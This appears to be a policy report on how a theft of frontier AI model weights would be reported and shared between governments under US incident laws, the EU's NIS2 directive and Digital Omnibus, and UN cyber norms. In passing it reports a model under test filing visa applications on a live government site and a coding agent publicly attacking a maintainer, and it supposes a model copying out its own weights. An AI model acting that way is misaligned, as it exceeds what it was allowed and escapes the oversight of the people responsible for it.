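The most relevant federal statute is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022, but companies do not have to report until a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is in force. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The Act gives companies 72 hours to report after they reasonably believe a covered incident has occurred.

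The draft rule would suit weight theft better than the state laws do. It covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality of a company's information systems, even without injury or interruption. It would apply to most companies above a certain size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. A large AI developer would probably fall in that sector, although the draft doesn't list AI developers as a separate category.

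Axios's *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that Congress has passed no law specific to AI incidents. In early August 2026, the White House showed companies a framework for overseeing advanced models but did not let them photograph or scan it. According to Axios's sources, the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. It could still include a confidential way to report them to the government, but outsiders would struggle to assess a duty that only a few companies have seen.

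The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

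"Breaches" and "hacks" would naturally include a theft of weights. But a task force's statement isn't a statute, and this one has no published definition or penalty. Most frontier developers would probably comply anyway to stay on good terms with the White House, but their duty would last only as long as the administration remained interested in it.

### Reporting a theft before anyone is harmed

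Gomez and colleagues have worked out in most detail what a better trigger might look like. They designed a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination ("escalate"), only information sharing or support ("alert"), or no international response ("discard"). An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. whether AI helped cause the incident;
2. whether the incident falls in an excluded area, such as military use;
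3. whether it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the exfiltration of weights, or a developer's loss of control;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm has occurred and how severe it is;
6. whether containing it requires several countries to work together;
7. whether irreversible damage in one country affects others;
8. whether it was a near miss that exposes a wider weakness.

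Exfiltration of weights triggers immediate escalation under the third criterion, whether or not harm is confirmed. This is modeled on health rules under which even a single case of certain diseases must be reported.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. They rated five as "escalate": a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a wave of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda. They rated two as "alert": an exposed database and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. They discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

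None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, so the study contains an argument for the weight trigger but no evidence of how it would perform. The sample is also small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

The order of the criteria creates a problem that a weight-theft case might have exposed. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and discards the incident if it didn't. But when a spy bribes an engineer to copy a model, AI need not have helped cause the theft. Read literally, the procedure would exclude the theft before the assessor reached the criterion meant to cover it. Checking for stolen weights first would fix this.

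The argument for acting before harm occurs rests on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. Stolen weights clearly meet the last condition, because the developer sees the theft while the victims of a later attack see only the attack. They also leave little time to intervene, because each new copy makes the weights harder to contain.

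It is more debatable whether severe harm is likely. A state might use a stolen model mainly to help its own companies catch up, and the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models led to no known catastrophe. But those models were far weaker than today's, and a government can't tell early on which kind of theft it is dealing with. Missing a warning could leave other countries unprepared for an attack, which is worse than taking up some officials' time with a false alarm. That favours a trigger based on the theft alone.

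A report to one government may not reach another. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement, but it does not require them to. Some US state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models. The table shows what each rule would require for a weight breach.

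| Law or rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline for first report | Duty to tell other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, general test | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National CSIRT or regulator | 24 hours | Other affected EU states, where appropriate |
| NIS2, cloud and data-centre criteria | Exfiltration of trade secrets, malicious compromise of service data, or a large financial loss | National CSIRT or regulator | 24 hours | Other affected EU states, where appropriate |
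| AI Act, Article 55 | One of four listed harms | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | None outside the EU; sharing is optional |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Five days | None outside the EU; sharing is optional |
| California SB 53 | Exfiltration of weights that results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None |
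| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
| CIRCIA, once a final rule is in force | Substantial loss of confidentiality, under the 2024 draft | CISA | 72 hours | None |
| White House task force statement, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials | Immediately | None |

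## How incident information passes between EU states

Once a company has reported a significant incident under NIS2, the authorities in the home state decide which other EU states to inform. The directive requires them to inform "affected" states "where appropriate" but defines neither term. The affected states are obvious when a cyberattack cuts the power on both sides of a border. They are much harder to identify when a model is stolen, because it can run anywhere.

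### The duty to inform other states

Article 23(6) requires the CSIRT, the regulator or the single point of contact to inform "the other affected Member States and ENISA" without undue delay. The single point of contact is the national office that handles liaison with other member states. The duty applies where appropriate, and in particular where the incident concerns two or more member states.

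This wording gives the home state wide discretion. Its officials decide whether a warning is appropriate, and the article doesn't require them to explain or even record a decision not to send one. A company must send its early warning within 24 hours, but the authorities have no fixed deadline for passing it on. The duty also covers only significant incidents, so if a CSIRT concludes that a theft of weights wasn't significant because no service went down, Article 23(6) doesn't require it to tell anyone.

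When the home state sends a warning, it must include the type of information the company supplied. The state must also protect the company's security, commercial interests and confidentiality, and Article 2(13) limits exchanges of confidential business information to what is relevant and proportionate. A developer could reasonably ask the authorities to leave out how it stores its weights, since other governments can assess the danger without those details. It would have a weaker case for withholding what the stolen model can do. States may also withhold information on national security grounds.

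Article 23(8) also lets a CSIRT or regulator ask its single point of contact to forward the company's notification to its counterparts in other affected states. The single point of contact must forward it if asked, but no one is required to ask. If AI weights were stolen, the original notification would be more useful than a summary, because an official who knows little about AI might leave out details another government needs.

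If the home state does not inform another state of an incident, that state will learn very little about it. ENISA briefs the national CSIRTs every six months on its findings from the notifications, but it bases them on anonymised summaries. An official in Lisbon might learn in October that a digital company somewhere in the EU lost confidential data in the spring, but would have no way of knowing that the data was a frontier model's weights.

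### Which states a copied file affects

Read literally, an "affected" state is one where the incident has already had some effect. Other parts of the directive use "potentially affected" to include risk. Article 15, for example, lets a CSIRT "potentially affected by an incident" ask its counterparts about it. Article 23(6) lacks the word "potentially", so a cautious lawyer could conclude that the home state has to warn only states that have already felt some effect.

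There is a good argument for a wider reading, because possible damage is enough to make an incident significant and the early warning has to flag a possible cross-border impact. It would be odd to collect that information on the first day and then wait for the damage before telling anyone abroad. For a weight breach, the duty would cover no other states under the narrower reading and all 26 under the wider one.

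| What makes a state "affected" | States covered after a weight theft | When the home state could identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone there has already suffered harm | Possibly none for months | After the thief uses the model, if investigators can link the attack to the theft |
| The intruder used servers there | Usually a few | Within days, if the developer's logs are good |
| Companies there face the same intruder | States with AI developers or large data centres | Once investigators understand the method |
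| The thief could use the model against it | All of them | As soon as the developer confirms the theft |

The last reading fits the danger best, but it would give 26 governments a sensitive secret that any of them could leak to the thief. The home state could reduce that risk by telling every state that a theft has occurred and what the model can do, while sending the technical details only to states where the intruder was active. Article 23 would allow this but doesn't require it.

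One country would often choose the interpretation for the whole EU. If an American developer came under Irish jurisdiction, for example, Irish officials would decide whether to tell Germany or Poland about a theft, even if most of the developer's European customers were German or Polish.

### The CSIRTs network

The home CSIRT can share incident information through the CSIRTs network without having to show that a particular state is affected. Under Article 15, the network's tasks include exchanging relevant information about incidents, near misses and threats. Its members are the national CSIRTs and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions. The Commission attends as an observer, and ENISA provides the secretariat.

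The network performs several of its more practical functions on request. A CSIRT whose country may be affected by an incident can ask to discuss it. The CSIRT of the country where the incident was discovered can ask the others to plan a coordinated response and, where possible, carry it out. Members also help each other on request, as far as their capacities allow.

Requests for information work well for incidents that outsiders can see. If banks in three countries go offline on the same morning, every other CSIRT knows what to ask about. If someone quietly copies a model, the other CSIRTs have no reason to ask, so they depend on the home CSIRT to tell them.

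If it does, the network could be useful in the first few days. The home CSIRT could circulate the address the files were sent to, and a CSIRT in another member state might find the server at a local hosting company. With luck, the police could seize it before the thief moved the weights elsewhere.

The network is less useful later, when the questions are about the model rather than the break-in. The AI Office has staff who could help answer them, and it is part of the Commission, which is an observer in the network. But Article 15 doesn't require anyone to connect those staff with the CSIRTs when a model is stolen.

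The CSIRTs network could fix part of this without new legislation. It writes its own rules of procedure, and Article 15 allows it to develop further cooperation on "categories of cyber threats and incidents" and on early warnings. The CSIRTs could agree to report any confirmed or strongly suspected weight breach to all members at once, with a short description of the model. The agreement would bind them only loosely, but officials would not have to interpret "affected" during a crisis.

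### From WannaCry to Log4Shell

The network's first large test came on 12 May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware began spreading. Within days it had locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The network, set up under the first NIS Directive, was only a few months old. ENISA formed a task force to support the national teams, which used procedures they had worked out with the agency beforehand. ENISA described the response as the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level.

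It is hard to say how much difference this made. The outbreak slowed mainly because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. The CSIRTs also didn't have to decide whether to tell each other about the outbreak, because it was on television.

The events before WannaCry are a closer parallel to a weight theft. The ransomware spread using EternalBlue, an attack tool widely believed to come from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the tool against hospitals and companies in other countries. The European network responded when those attacks began, long after the theft. Stolen weights would be even harder to deal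 with, because no software update protects against everything a model can do.

In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. Members of the CSIRTs network divided up work that individual teams would have struggled to do alone. They pooled their advisories, and the Dutch cybersecurity centre maintained a public list of affected software that others could consult and add to. But the flaw was already public, and no company had a secret to protect, so the case doesn't show whether a CSIRT would share news of a stolen model when only it and the victim knew about the theft.

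When the Commission proposed NIS2 in 2020, it found that member states did not share information systematically, and that this weakened their common picture of threats. NIS2 introduced peer reviews to build trust. In these reviews, experts from at least two other states examine, for example, how well a country's CSIRT works. Participation is voluntary, and the country under review decides whether to publish the result. The CSIRTs network must also assess its own cooperation every two years, starting in January 2025, but it reports to the NIS Cooperation Group, and the directive doesn't require publication. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking whether sharing has improved since 2020.

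### EU-CyCLONe and the crisis blueprint

The EU has a second network for the largest incidents, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe). Its members are the national authorities that manage cyber crises, and ENISA again provides the secretariat. The Commission is normally an observer, but it becomes a full participant when an actual or potential large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers.

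CSIRTs exchange technical details, while EU-CyCLONe assesses what an incident means for the countries involved, proposes ways to limit the damage and helps political leaders make decisions. A serious weight theft would call for this work too, since a CSIRT can't decide for a government which encrypted systems to replace first.

A theft of weights is hard to get onto EU-CyCLONe's agenda. NIS2 defines a large-scale incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two member states. A theft of weights does neither on the first day. Article 16 mentions "potential" large-scale incidents, so EU-CyCLONe could discuss the theft early if its members wanted to. But the home state doesn't have to raise it, and officials who look for disruption may not see a reason to.

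In June 2025 the member states adopted a new EU blueprint for cyber crisis management, which updates a plan from 2017. ENISA had recommended a revision six months earlier. The blueprint assigns roles as a crisis grows: the CSIRTs network handles the technical side, EU-CyCLONe coordinates between governments, and the Council of the EU, where the governments' ministers meet, makes the political decisions. The blueprint is a recommendation, so states don't have to follow it.

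The blueprint's plan suits attacks whose effects become more visible as they grow. If ransomware spreads from one hospital to fifty, the visible damage will prompt officials to escalate the case. With stolen weights, the best time to involve political leaders is at the start, when the theft has had the fewest visible effects. The blueprint also calls for joint exercises, and simulating a weight theft would be a cheap way to test whether the CSIRTs would escalate the case at all.

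### Governments outside the EU

Article 23(6) refers only to member states. If a thief took weights from a developer in Paris and stored them on a server in Singapore, France would have no duty under NIS2 to tell Singapore. It would also have no duty to tell the United States, even though most of the companies the thief might target next are there.

The directive lets non-EU countries cooperate in two ways. Under Article 17, the EU can conclude international agreements that let them take part in some activities of the CSIRTs network, EU-CyCLONe or the Cooperation Group. These are formal treaties, so they have to be in place well before an incident. Article 10 is more flexible and allows national CSIRTs to establish ties with their counterparts outside the EU and exchange relevant information with them. Where they do, the member state must make sure the exchange is effective and secure, using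 tools such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit how far recipients can pass information on.

Cooperation under Article 10 is optional, so each CSIRT chooses its own partners. The Dutch CSIRT might therefore learn of a theft of AI weights in the United States while the Bulgarian CSIRT does not. The Dutch team could pass the warning to the rest of the CSIRTs network only if the label applied by the American sender allowed it to be shared.

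### The dispute over a single entry point

The EU is now renegotiating how reports enter this system. According to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), one attack can trigger several reporting duties, and the company may have to report to different authorities in different member states. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that ENISA build a single entry point for the whole EU, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. A company would submit its report once, and the entry point would deliver it to every authority entitled to receive it.

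The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives the Commission's slogan for this, "report once, share many". The entire package, which also deals with cookie banners and data protection, is estimated to save at least €5 billion by 2029.

The proposal would not in itself mean that more states are told about an incident. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, it keeps the existing reporting thresholds, deadlines and recipients. French officials would still receive a French developer's report and decide which other states were affected. Once they had decided, a common system could let them pass the report on much faster.

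In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to a single EU-wide reporting system in a paper circulated as the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Their most serious argument is that a system holding incident reports from 27 countries would gather information about the weaknesses of companies and public bodies in one place, making it a very attractive target for attackers. If it failed, reporting could also stop everywhere at once.

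They also argued that companies trust their national CSIRT because they have worked with it for years, and that reporting is the first step in getting its help. Sending reports through an EU system could weaken that relationship. They added that most companies operate in one or a few countries, so a central system would complicate matters for the majority without simplifying cross-border reports. They proposed an ENISA website that would tell companies where and how to report but would not collect reports.

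The Commission had already answered some of this in slides from a 13 February meeting, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The slides describe the entry point as a "tool/conduit" that would leave direct contact with national authorities intact. Countries could connect their existing platforms to it, and it could work without storing data centrally. Avoiding central storage would meet much of the security objection, although an attacker who controlled the system could still read reports as they passed through.

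The security argument is weaker for weight breaches. The six states are worried about an attacker who steals thousands of reports at once, but a thief who has taken a model wants only one report, to find out whether the victim has noticed and what investigators know. If the home state warns all the others, that report will be in 27 national systems, and the thief can choose the least protected one. Large AI developers also sell to customers across the EU, so the point about most companies operating in a few countries doesn't apply to them.

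Some governments opposed the plan, but Luxembourg welcomed the entry point on condition that it worked with the country's own reporting tools, according to comments collected in March in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how other countries would see a report if a company ticked the cross-border box but the data stayed in Luxembourg. The directive does not specify how Article 23(6) would work in that case.

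Another Luxembourg regulator suggested adding AI Act incidents to the system, which the Commission had left out. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, asked for the same in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). For stolen weights this would be the most valuable change, because the same report could go to both the CSIRT and the AI Office. It would also be cheap. In its slides, the Commission estimated that the system would initially cost €6 million, plus €500,000 for each additional law.

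The Council has since moved most of the way towards the six states' position. In May, Cyprus, which was chairing the negotiations, proposed that each country set up a national entry point and that ENISA run only an information point. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) explains that the national systems should be able to exchange data, to make cross-border notification easier in future. According to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, more than a dozen states supported the compromise, and Estonia suggested developing common open-source software.

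AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the governments had hoped to settle their position on the whole package in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time. Their ambassadors agreed on a position on 21 October, according to the Dutch government's *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). The agreed text keeps the national entry points and the ENISA information point and also contains provisions on cross-border notifications, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. These provisions may need more thought, as one delegation asked how the cross-border system would work in practice in comments the Council of the EU circulated during the negotiations.

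Members of the European Parliament had not agreed on a position by 22 October, and talks with the Parliament cannot begin until they do, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). EU leaders asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until a new law takes effect, a report of stolen weights will reach other EU states only if officials in the home state decide to send it.

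## What UN norms ask states to tell each other about cyber incidents

Outside the EU, no global treaty requires one state to tell another that hackers have stolen data from a company on its territory. The nearest thing to a worldwide rule is the UN's 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. These ask states to cooperate in several ways after learning of an incident, but none plainly asks the victim of a theft to announce it.

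### Where the norms come from

Governments have discussed cyber threats at the UN since the late 1990s, mostly in small groups of experts. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) recounts that in 2010 one group found that states had no shared understanding of how they should behave. The fourth group agreed on the 11 norms in 2015. Later that year the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all UN members to be guided by them.

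Each norm is only a sentence or two long. Experts from 25 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on guidance for each one in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021, document A/76/135).

The norms are "voluntary" and "non-binding". They express what other states expect but create no legal duty, so no court can order a state to comply. Other governments can still cite a norm when they criticise a state that ignores it or explain why they are imposing sanctions. The norms also don't forbid anything that international law otherwise allows, which matters for espionage because no treaty generally prohibits it.

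The 2021 guidance says in some places that states "should" do something, in others that they "should consider" it, and in many only that they "can" or "could". Most of the passages on sharing information use the weaker wording.

### The norms that bear on notification

Six of the norms could affect what states tell each other after a weight breach.

| Norm | What it asks of states |
|---|---|
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including its context, the difficulty of identifying the attacker, and the consequences |
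| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of technology |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious acts hit another state's critical infrastructure, or when such acts come from their own territory |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on remedies |
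| (k) | Not harm another state's authorised response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad |

Norm (b) is mainly about not blaming the wrong country. The United Nations guidance asks a victim state to weigh the technical evidence, the scale of the incident and its bearing on international security. After a weight breach, the home state could therefore consider what the stolen model can do, as well as how the intruder got in. But the only foreign government the guidance encourages it to consult is the one whose territory the attack seems to have come from, and that government may itself have stolen the weights.

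Norm (d) only asks states to consider how best to exchange information, and its guidance is about crime and terrorism. It covers matters such as preserving electronic evidence and helping foreign investigators promptly. That would suit a case where a gang steals weights to sell them, but not theft by an intelligence service. On the first day, the home state may not know which of the two it is dealing with.

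Norm (h) applies only to critical infrastructure, but each state decides what it counts as critical. A government could designate its frontier AI developers, or their data centres, in advance. If a thief then broke in, the government's requests for help would fall under the norm, and other states should offer whatever help is reasonably available, though they are not expected to guarantee a result. But a government asks for help from the countries it thinks can provide it, and those may not be the countries that most need a warning.

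Norm (j) covers the flaw that let the thief in, but not the stolen weights, which aren't a vulnerability. If the intruder exploited an unknown weakness in widely used software, the home state should encourage the developer to report it so that the software's maker can fix it, which would also benefit other AI developers. The guidance also suggests that states develop rules for sharing technical information about severe incidents, but leaves this to them.

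Norm (k) protects the teams that would handle the warning. A government that had stolen weights would have a strong motive to break into the home state's CSIRT and find out what the investigators know. The norm rules out harming the team's systems, though a spy could argue that reading its files does no harm. The norm also rules out using response teams for attacks. This helps notification because a government will tell a foreign CSIRT more if it believes the team won't pass the details to its own country's hackers.

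### When stolen weights pass through another country

Norm (c) is the most useful norm here. Under the United Nations guidance, it applies when a state knows, or learns from a notification made in good faith, that a wrongful act is "emanating from or transiting through its territory". The state should then take all appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the situation. It doesn't have to monitor all internet traffic, and if it lacks the capacity to act, it can ask other states or private companies for help.

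Suppose an intruder copies weights from a developer in Canada to a rented server in Malaysia, intending to move them elsewhere later. If Canada tells Malaysia, Malaysia should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The guidance also makes it easier for the two states to talk, because Malaysia can acknowledge the message without accepting Canada's account, and the use of its territory doesn't in itself make it responsible for the theft.

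The guidance is less clear about whether Canada should send that message. An affected state should notify the state from which the activity is "emanating", but this passage doesn't mention states that the activity only passes through. Canada would still have good reason to tell Malaysia, because Canada wants the server seized.

A country that preferred not to act could dispute whether the theft was an "internationally wrongful act". In law, the term normally means that a state has breached an international obligation. A criminal gang's theft of weights would break national law but may not meet that definition, and governments disagree about when cyber espionage violates another state's sovereignty. If a model copied out its own weights, there might be no state or group behind the act. The guidance mentions non-state actors, which supports a broader reading, but a reluctant government would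 have a respectable argument for the narrower one.

Malaysia could also say that the theft was over. The guidance expects states to end "ongoing activity", and copying the files may take only hours or days. Canada could reply that the activity continues for as long as someone stores or runs the stolen model in Malaysia. Canada's view seems better, since otherwise a thief could put the copy outside the norm just by finishing the transfer. The guidance doesn't settle the question, because it was written with attacks in mind, not stolen files that remain dangerous.

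### The missing duty to warn

Norm (c) covers only the countries on the intruder's route, not those the thief might later attack with the model. The closest provision for those countries in the 2021 guidance is a passage on transparency, under which states "could consider" voluntarily sharing information about threats and incidents so that others learn of growing dangers earlier. Warning every country would be in the spirit of this passage, but a home state that warned nobody would not clearly breach any of the 11 norms.

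Norm (i) is a possible way around this. It asks states to seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques, and a stolen model retrained to help with any cyberattack is arguably such a tool. But the guidance on this norm covers preventive measures, such as certifying products and prohibiting hidden backdoors. It doesn't ask states to warn others when a dangerous tool has already got out.

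The gap existed before frontier AI. The norms were almost two years old when the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue attack tool in 2017, and they did not clearly require whoever had lost it to warn other governments. A new norm could therefore cover both stolen attack tools and stolen AI weights without mentioning AI. It might say that a state should promptly warn others when it learns of the theft of a capability that could cause serious harm across borders.

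### The directory of contacts

The UN opened a global directory of points of contact on 9 May 2024 so that a state that wants to send a warning can find out whom to call. States can nominate a diplomatic contact, often in the foreign ministry, and a technical one, often in the national CSIRT. Participation is voluntary, and more than 100 of the UN's 193 members had joined by early 2025.

The directory grew out of a UN cybersecurity working group that was open to all member states and met from 2021 to 2025. The group's chair, the Singaporean ambassador Gafoor (2025), described the directory's progress in the final report he put forward for adoption. The UN Secretariat tests the contacts by sending them a "ping" every six months. The group held a simulation exercise over four days in March 2025, and the report includes a request that the UN's disarmament office organise such exercises regularly.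 The report contains no figures on how many contacts answered the pings and no findings from the exercise, so outsiders can't tell how well the directory would work in an emergency.

The Secretariat has also drafted a template for messages. The 2021 experts had suggested that a template could list the technical data needed and the nature of the request, but still let a state write when some of the information is missing. That flexibility would suit a weight breach. Gafoor reports that states want the template to remain optional so that it doesn't slow down urgent messages, and want technical requests to be factual and objective. A home state could add a description of the stolen model, but nothing prompts it to.

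Some evidence suggests that governments bypass the directory in serious cases. In July 2026 Russia complained that countries accusing it of cyberattacks had not used the directory, although all of them had joined it. France answered that it had exhausted the appropriate channels, and Germany said it had used direct bilateral channels. Neither claimed to have used the directory, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026). Russia wants to improve the directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information-security association NAIIS.

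France and Germany have embassies in Moscow, so they had other ways to get a message through. The directory would be more useful to a government that needs to reach a country it rarely deals with, such as a small state where a thief has rented a server. The people listed may know little about AI models, but states could solve this by adding a contact from their national AI institute, if they have one. Germany told the same meeting that it had decided to set up such an institute.

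### Regional arrangements

Regional bodies began building similar channels earlier. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, adopted 16 confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and 2016. These are practical steps to keep misunderstandings from turning into conflicts. Members name contact points, share threat information and consult each other when a cyber incident might raise tensions.

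The consultations are the OSCE's main addition because they give a worried state a recognised way to ask another what is going on. But the measures are also voluntary, and, as in the EU's CSIRTs network, a state can only ask about a theft it has heard of. China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States, isn't an OSCE member. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, includes both China and the United States and has its own contact directory.

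Gafoor notes that regional channels can't replace a global one, because some states belong to no regional organisation and some regional organisations don't work on cybersecurity. The UN has therefore adopted eight voluntary confidence-building measures of its own. In July 2026 the EU called for states to start using them soon, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

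### AI in the UN's new permanent forum

The working group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025 and handed over to the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on the subject. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomes the forum but argues that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to agree on norms.

The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in July. The calendar of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists the first meetings of its two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. One group will discuss specific security challenges and the other help for countries with fewer resources. Review conferences will take place every five years, starting in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

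The UN Global Mechanism may be slow to produce anything new because it decides by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, warned in April that treating consensus as unanimity would slow the Mechanism down and dilute its ambitions. In July China objected to letting the chair choose a topic based on which one seemed to have the most support, saying this would amount to voting. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the old working groups had an end date, which forced governments to agree on a text before time ran out, while a permanent forum has no such pressure.

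The 2025 final report has one paragraph on AI in its discussion of threats. It notes that AI models have made malicious activity easier and stresses the need to secure AI systems and their training data, a point that IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, also highlights. The paragraph doesn't mention weights. Securing an AI system could well include protecting its weights from theft, but the report doesn't call for anyone to disclose such a theft.

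The digital-rights group Access Now observed in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security* that AI had become a major topic by July 2026. Most speakers worried about attackers using AI, and a few also talked about attacks on the models. In the United Nations transcript for 20 July, Mexico lists model security and the capacity to respond to incidents among its concerns, Colombia calls for measures to protect AI systems, and Singapore cites the need to "defend AI as a target", but none of the three mentions the theft of weights.

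Portugal came closer, though it did not mention AI models. It described state-linked groups that collect intellectual property and technological know-how on a large scale, and said this raised serious concerns about compliance with the norms. That fairly describes a state stealing weights. But none of the 11 norms expressly prohibits stealing trade secrets.

Türkiye made the most detailed proposal. It suggested that the Mechanism explore:

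- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying high-capacity AI models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- structured information sharing on AI-enabled incidents;
- closer links with other international work on AI.

Sharing information about incidents would help receiving states most, but the proposal's wording is too narrow to cover weight breaches. An "AI-enabled" incident is one in which somebody uses AI to do harm, so the term excludes cases where a bribed engineer copies a model. Adding incidents that compromise advanced models would fix this.

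Switzerland saw no need for new norms or confidence-building measures on AI, because the existing ones apply to any technology. *Australian Statement on Existing and Potential Threats* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2026) similarly describes the tools already available as well placed to meet current threats. Both are right about the break-in itself, which the norms treat like any other. But the norms don't call for victims to warn third countries about thefts of any kind, including thefts of AI weights.

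New Zealand and Estonia didn't want the Mechanism to duplicate AI negotiations elsewhere in the UN. That is reasonable for questions such as how developers should train their models. A weight breach is harder to assign to one forum because it is a cyber incident whose consequences depend on AI, so each forum could leave it to the other.

Several smaller countries asked for the kind of warning that would be needed after a weight breach. Nauru wanted plainly worded threat assessments and "early warning that reaches small administrations", and Indonesia wanted shared early-warning arrangements. Such warnings would help because a country with a handful of cybersecurity staff is unlikely to discover by itself that an attacker is using a stolen model.

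### Whether voluntary norms change what states do

The first argument for the norms is that states widely accept them. Kastelic finds no record of any state explicitly opposing them during the 2021–2025 talks, although some questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness. Governments also use the norms to justify action. In July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on people and organisations that it accused of supporting Russian cyberattacks. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, describes the use of such proxies as contrary to the norms. Some states also apply the norms at home. Switzerland told the July plenary that it works to prevent the misuse of servers on its territory, in line with norm (c).

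The argument against these norms is that some states have continued to violate them. Russia was one of the 25 states that agreed on the 2021 guidance. Five years later, Britain told the UN that it had backed attributing an attempted attack on Poland's energy system to Russian intelligence, and that the attack could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter. Russia denies such accusations and says its accusers have provided no evidence. Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking its infrastructure.

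An earlier promise about trade secrets is a closer parallel to the theft of weights. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain, and the G20 group of large economies made a similar pledge that November. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, before either promise. By late 2018 American officials were again accusing China of this kind of theft. The agreement may have reinforced a change already under way, but it doesn't seem to have kept China from resuming the theft.

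States disagree about the remedy. Russia wants legally binding agreements, while the United States told the July plenary that such agreements were impossible as long as some members were attacking others. Binding duties to notify already exist for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

A voluntary norm on notification would also be harder to uphold than a norm against attacks. Other governments can condemn an attack that shuts down a hospital, but they could criticise a state for keeping quiet about stolen weights only if the theft later became public. The norm could still help officials persuade cautious colleagues to share a warning, because they could point to an agreed expectation.

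### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from outside the UN's cyber talks. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

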